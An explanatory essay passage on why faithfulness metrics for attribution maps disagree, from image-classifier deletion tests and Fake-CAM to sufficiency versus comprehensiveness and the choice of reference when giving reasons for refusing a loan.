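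AHA offers a sharper test because the classifier influences its unrefined version only during training. To draw a map, this version passes the photograph and the class name through a separate image network called DINOv3 and a trained decoder. *Learn to Rank* took a version trained to explain one transformer, ViT-B/32, and scored its maps on another, ViT-B/16, using correctly classified photographs.

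| Method | Trained or optimised for | Difference on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AHA | ViT-B/16 | 0.715 |
| AHA | ViT-B/32 | 0.650 |
| MDA | ViT-B/16 | 0.624 |
| MDA | ViT-B/32 | 0.473 |

MDA (Metric-Driven Attributions) searches for the best patch order for each image separately. On ViT-B/16, AHA maps made for ViT-B/32 beat MDA maps made for ViT-B/16 itself. In the opposite direction, AHA maps for ViT-B/16 got 0.683 on ViT-B/32, below the 0.708 of MDA maps made for that network. *Learn to Rank* presents the successful transfer as a strength, since it saves retraining, and notes that accurate networks tend to rely on similar evidence. That is probably true, but it also means that a map can get a high difference without containing anything specific to the network it is supposed to explain. Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector raised the same problem with LeRF.

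Another experiment in *Learn to Rank* retrained a ViT-B/16 on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle. The retrained network recognised 100% of the sunglasses pictures with circles. The unrefined AHA, which was trained on the original network, still marked the usual features of sunglasses. During refinement, which uses the retrained network, the map moved towards the circle.

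The maps' advantage also depends on the particular test they were built for. MDA's own protocol uses 5,000 photographs that the network classifies with high confidence, with a black fill for deletion and a blur adapted to each image for insertion. Under this protocol, MDA beat TIS by 0.624 to 0.565. The lead came entirely from insertion (0.856 against 0.761), since MDA's deletion score was worse (0.232 against 0.196). On all 50,000 validation photographs, with each score averaged over black, mean and blur fills, TIS beat MDA by 0.496 to 0.456.

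Direct optimisation can also exploit the network's weaknesses. *Learn to Rank* warns that training on single pixels could find fine patterns that disrupt the classifier without marking anything important, much as adversarial attacks do. It therefore trains on square regions of at least 8 × 8 pixels, varies the grid's size and position, and penalises isolated peaks. The need for these precautions suggests that the score alone doesn't distinguish maps that find the evidence from maps that exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

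### Fake-CAM and a different way to combine scores

A map can get a nearly perfect score without any training. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) showed this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 0 in the top left pixel and 1 everywhere else, regardless of the image or the network.

Fake-CAM was aimed at two scores that are computed by multiplying the image by the map. Average drop is the average percentage by which the output then falls, with rises counted as zero. Increase in confidence is the share of images on which the output rises. Multiplying by Fake-CAM blacks out a single pixel, so its average drop is practically 0, the best possible. If blacking out one pixel is as likely to raise the output as to lower it, its increase in confidence should be around 50%. Among the real methods that *Learn to Rank* reports on a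 ViT-B/16, the best got an average drop of 11.2% and an increase in confidence of 45.6%.

This trick doesn't work on deletion and insertion, because almost all of Fake-CAM's values are tied and the order of removal is therefore arbitrary. If the test breaks ties at random and uses the same fill value for both, the expected difference between the two scores is 0.

Poppi and colleagues' own remedy was a combined score called ADCC, which is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

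ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop))

Coherency measures how similar the map stays when the method is applied again to the image multiplied by that map. Complexity is the map's average value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fake-CAM has a coherency of 1 and an average drop of about 0, but its complexity is almost 1. On an image with 50,176 pixels, 1 − complexity is about 0.00002, and ADCC is about 0.00006.

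A harmonic mean is close to zero whenever one of its parts is, so good scores on two parts can't make up for a terrible score on the third. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores does allow this, since a large enough gain on deletion can offset any loss on insertion.

But ADCC catches Fake-CAM by penalising broad maps, so it also penalises a correct map of a network that uses the whole picture. It can also reward a small map that ignores the network. For example, a fixed blob in the middle of every picture has a coherency of 1. If its complexity is 0.2 and the average drop is 40%, its ADCC is 0.77.

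How the scores are combined can also change a ranking, even if the scores themselves stay the same. In the three-feature model, one could take the harmonic mean of the insertion score and 1 − the deletion score instead of subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score.

| Order | Insertion | Deletion | Difference | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
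| a, c, b | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| a, b, c | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.46 |

Both put c, a, b first, but they disagree about which of the other two orders is worse.

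## Criteria that prefer opposite explanations, and the case of loan refusals

Most of the conflicts so far come from image classifiers, where strange-looking inputs could always explain part of the disagreement. Tables are simpler because each column usually means something on its own. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) compares three metrics on tables and concludes that there is little consensus among them, though its detailed results show more agreement than this suggests.

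### Three metrics on five tables

They used a synthetic dataset and four public ones, which contain census records (Adult), German credit applications, emails labeled as spam or not spam (Spambase), and motion-sensor readings of people's activities (HAR). The tables have between 14 and 561 columns. They trained a linear model and a three-layer neural network on each dataset.

They computed attribution maps with DeepSHAP, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Each method explains an output relative to a reference input, so they ran it with four references: the median of every column, a sample of the training data, the five most similar rows, and five rows from the opposite class. That makes 12 combinations, to which they added random maps. For the linear models they also added a "ground truth" map, each feature's value times its coefficient. (As in the two-pixel model, this is the right map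 only for a reference of zero.)

The three metrics work very differently:

- PGI (prediction gap on important features) adds small random noise to the k highest-ranked features and averages the size of the change in output. Higher is better.
- ABC (area under the ablation curve) perturbs the features in order of importance and records how the model's performance falls.
- BND (bottleneck distance) changes no inputs. It summarises the shape of each method's whole collection of maps and measures how far that shape is from the shapes of the other methods. The method closest to the rest wins.

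Barr and colleagues published the top three combinations under each metric. ABC and PGI list the same three in the same order on all five datasets, though they diverge further down the list, according to the paper's correlations. BND's first choice never matches theirs, and only 4 of its 15 top-three entries also appear in their top three. The paper says the table shows no consistent agreement, but that is not true of ABC and PGI. There may be an error somewhere, since the paper's count of the entries adds up to 46 and the table has 45.

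There is little reason to think that BND, the odd one out, measures faithfulness. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that it measures only similarity, so if most of the candidate maps are poor, it will probably choose a poor one.

They also tested the metrics against a known order. Starting from the ground-truth maps of the linear model on the synthetic data, they shuffled the maps among a growing share of rows. ABC got steadily worse, as it should. BND hardly changed until more than half of the rows were shuffled, and PGI didn't move consistently in one direction.

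PGI probably fails because it measures how sensitive the model is to small changes, while the ground-truth map describes each feature's whole contribution. On a linear model, noise of a given size changes the logit by an amount that depends only on the coefficients, not on the row's values. A map borrowed from another row picks features with coefficients that are about as large on average, so shuffling the maps should barely change PGI, a result that looks like measurement error.

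PGI's results also depend on its settings. For Integrated Gradients on Spambase, which has 57 columns, the best reference was the opposite class for k up to 11, the training sample for k from 12 to 41, and the column medians for larger k. Replacing the Gaussian noise with another kind of perturbation changed the ranking again.

Metrics for text disagree as well. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) used four language models to apply two yes-or-no faithfulness metrics to explanations in words for questions from *ECQA*, a commonsense dataset that includes written explanations. The metrics gave opposite verdicts on 48% of the explanations on average, ranging from 36% with Mistral-7B to 54% with Llama-70B. The same metric passed the explanation in about 70% of these cases, so part of the disagreement may come from that metric being more lenient. Leniency alone can't explain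 the other 30%, in which only the other metric passed the explanation.

### Three criteria, three winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define this kind of conflict precisely. Two criteria are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, there are two explanations of the same output such that one criterion strictly prefers the first and the other strictly prefers the second. A single case is enough, so the definition doesn't measure how often the criteria conflict in practice.

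They prove it for three common criteria: infidelity (the value-based score described earlier), comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let N be the set of features an explanation marks as important. For an attribution map, N is usually the k features with the highest values.

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without N), higher is better
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(N alone), lower is better

DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text, where one can delete words without needing a fill value. (This sufficiency is unrelated to the one in LATEC.) If N holds the top k features of a map, comprehensiveness is f(x) − M(k) and sufficiency is f(x) − I(k), where M(k) and I(k) are the outputs at step k of a deletion run and an insertion run. Comprehensiveness therefore uses one point from the deletion curve, and sufficiency uses one point from the insertion curve.

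The proof uses a model with four yes-or-no features, all present in the input. Its output is 20. Removing only feature 1 lowers the output to 8, and removing only feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it to 17, 18 or 19, respectively. With just two features present, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Infidelity removes one feature at a time here, and the other two criteria use the top two features of each map.

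| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Q: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| T: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

For map Q, the single-feature drops are 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the map's errors are −10, 1, 1 and 0, and its mean squared error is 25.5. Features 2 and 3 alone give an output of 7, so sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. Removing them leaves features 1 and 4 and an output of 5, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15.

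Each criterion ranks a different map first, and infidelity and comprehensiveness rank the three maps in opposite orders. The model is ordinary, because adding a feature never lowers its output and dividing the outputs by 20 turns them into probabilities.

Interactions between features cause the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. On an additive model, the two scores would have the same sum for every map, as insertion and deletion do. Here they add up to 33 for P, 28 for Q and 33 for T. Infidelity can rank maps differently from both even without interactions, because it depends on a map's values, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on which features the map ranks highest.

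### Locating a disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues describe every such criterion by three choices: which altered inputs it compares with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the comparisons into one number. They rewrite eight existing criteria this way, and each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Seven of the eight are listed below.

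| Criterion | Altered input | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | output falls | one comparison |
| Sufficiency | only named features kept | output stays high | one comparison |
| AOPC | top k features replaced, for several k | output falls | mean |
| PGI | noise on top k features, for several k | output moves either way | mean |
| Insertion | top k features on a blurred copy, for several k | output is high | mean |
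| Infidelity | random change | output falls by the amount the map predicts | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random set of fixed size replaced | larger falls where the map's values add up to more | correlation |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank maps Q and T differently because they test each map on different altered inputs and score the model's output in opposite directions. For Q, sufficiency runs the model on features 2 and 3, and comprehensiveness runs it on features 1 and 4. For T, sufficiency uses features 3 and 4, and comprehensiveness uses features 1 and 2. A high output is better for sufficiency, so Q wins with 7 against T's 6. A low output is better for comprehensiveness, so T wins with 1 against Q's 5. Combination plays no part, since each criterion makes a single comparison.

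AOPC and PGI can conflict even with the same altered inputs and the same averaging, because AOPC measures how far the output falls, while PGI measures the size of the change in either direction. Suppose one map puts first a feature whose replacement raises the output by 0.3, and another puts first a feature whose replacement lowers it by 0.2. PGI gives the first map a higher score, and AOPC gives the second a higher score.

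The scheme covers only criteria that keep the model fixed and compare its outputs on different inputs. That excludes ROAR, which trains a new model, and presumably BND, which alters no input.

### Which reasons to give for refusing a loan

These choices matter where the law requires an explanation. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the principal reasons in an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, explains the rule in an official commentary.

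According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender's reasons for refusing a loan must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. There is no fixed number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

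No single method is required either. Under the commentary, a lender can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of those who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It can also use another method that produces substantially similar results.

The CFPB said in 2022 that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but as Shanklin and colleagues note, the statute and the commentary still stand, and a 2026 rule that changed other parts of Regulation B did not change the notice requirements.

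Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) from Wells Fargo, a large US bank, describe a procedure for complex models in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They take the logit of the predicted probability of default, so a higher value is worse for the applicant. They then choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve and divide the difference between the two applicants' logits among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons for refusal.

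If the model is additive, each factor's share is the change from switching that factor to the reference value. With two interacting factors, the procedure computes this change twice, once with the other factor at the applicant's value and once with it at the reference value, and takes the average. The general version, Baseline Shapley (B-Shap), averages over every order in which the factors could switch.

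The reference plays the same role here as the fill value in a deletion test, and the choice of reference can change the reasons. Suppose each percentage point of credit utilisation (the share of the credit limit in use) adds 0.05 to the logit, and each year of credit history subtracts 0.2. An applicant has 70% utilisation and 4 years of history. Against a barely approved reference with 40% utilisation and 6 years of history, utilisation accounts for 1.5 of the logit difference and history for 0.4. Against an excellent reference with 30% and 20 years, utilisation accounts for 2.0 and history for 3.2, so history becomes the main reason.

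Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open and say that their method works with any. They say the common choice is a profile with the best or nearly best value on every factor, but they consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. Using the nearest point on the approval boundary would show the applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval. But the boundary is only an estimate, and a separate reference for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers. Another option is the nearest point reachable by changing only the factors that the applicant can influence.

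Shanklin and colleagues find good grounds for using a reference near the approval standard. A notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and one of its legal purposes is to teach applicants where they fell short. One of the CFPB's two methods also compares the applicant with those who just passed. But the other method uses all applicants, so the commentary allows such a reference without requiring it.

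They find no such grounds for the way B-Shap treats interactions. In their example, a short history and high utilisation together add 4 to the logit, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency (late payments) adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | B-Shap share | Fall in the logit if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
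| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either short history or high utilisation would help the applicant more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries. If the utilisation figure were a mistake in the records, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the notices for this applicant differently. Delinquency and inquiries alone raise the logit 5.5 above the reference, more than any other pair, so sufficiency gives the highest score to the B-Shap notice, which names them. Comprehensiveness gives a higher score to a notice that names delinquency and either utilisation or history, because correcting either of those pairs lowers the logit by 7, while correcting delinquency and inquiries lowers it by 5.5. If approval required a fall of 6,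 correcting both factors in the B-Shap notice would not be enough, but correcting both factors in either of the other notices would.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a safe replacement. If the model added 4 when either history or utilisation was bad, and both were bad, correcting only one would change nothing, so neither would appear to matter. The commentary doesn't settle this, because its two example methods assume a separate score for each factor, as on a traditional scorecard, and don't account for joint effects.

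Shanklin and colleagues also show that choosing the k largest B-Shap shares is the same as maximising a kind of faithfulness correlation. This measure draws groups of factors at random, switches each group to the reference values, and correlates the fall in the logit with the fraction of the named factors in the group. The weights favour very small and very large groups. With four factors, each single factor and each group of three gets twice the weight of each pair. B-Shap maximises this score by construction, so we can't use the score to test the procedure, but it shows what counts as a principal reason under the procedure. Shanklin and colleagues leave it to later work to justify using a correlation and the response it rewards.

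Another problem arises when a lender groups related fields into one factor. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for revolving credit could reflect high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit, and that Shapley values don't determine which the notice should name.

### Measurement error or different questions

If metrics conflict because of measurement error, researchers should find and remove the error, but if the metrics measure different things, the conflict will remain however accurate the measurements are, and people have to choose which question they want to answer.

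The best evidence for error comes from Rong and colleagues, whose fill raised the correlation between MoRF and LeRF rankings on CIFAR-10 from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining. If the two orders disagreed only because they measure different things, a cleaner fill should not have brought their rankings closer, so much of the original conflict on CIFAR-10 must have come from the test. Rong and colleagues say that their Food-101 results support this, though on that dataset the new fill brought the two orders closer only with retraining.

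The best argument that sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure different things is that they conflict even when there is no measurement error. In the four-feature model, every output is exact, no input is out-of-distribution, and there is no retraining, so better measurement can't reconcile them. Even Rong and colleagues, who set out to make the two removal orders agree, say of the inconsistency left under ROAD that "perfect agreement might not even be desirable". One order may reward a method that is especially good at finding irrelevant pixels, which is a different skill from finding the most important ones.

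Shanklin and colleagues favor the view that the criteria test different things. They think people share a general idea of faithfulness, an accurate account of how the model behaves, but that this idea leaves open what an explanation is supposed to show. A list of words may be meant to show that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to produce it. A map may be meant to predict how the output will change, or only to rank the features. Until that is specified, the explanation can be neither accurate nor inaccurate.

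This argument is strong, but another of theirs is weaker. They say that since each rewritten criterion reproduces its original exactly, the criteria must differ in what they measure and not in how well they measure it. But an exactly defined quantity can still be a poor estimate of something else, like the reading of a thermometer that is always two degrees too high. People usually do use a deletion score on photographs as an estimate of something else, because grey pixels stand in for missing information.

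Disagreement caused by the choice of reference can reflect a flawed measurement or two different questions. When a network labels a photograph "ship", a grey or blurred reference image serves only to represent missing information, so if the two references produce different rankings, at least one of them represents it poorly. A refused loan applicant, however, can sensibly ask how she differs from someone who barely qualified, and also how she differs from an ideal customer. Both questions have correct answers, which can name different reasons. Shanklin and colleagues say the choice of reference may count as part of the question or as part of the measurement, depending on the setting.
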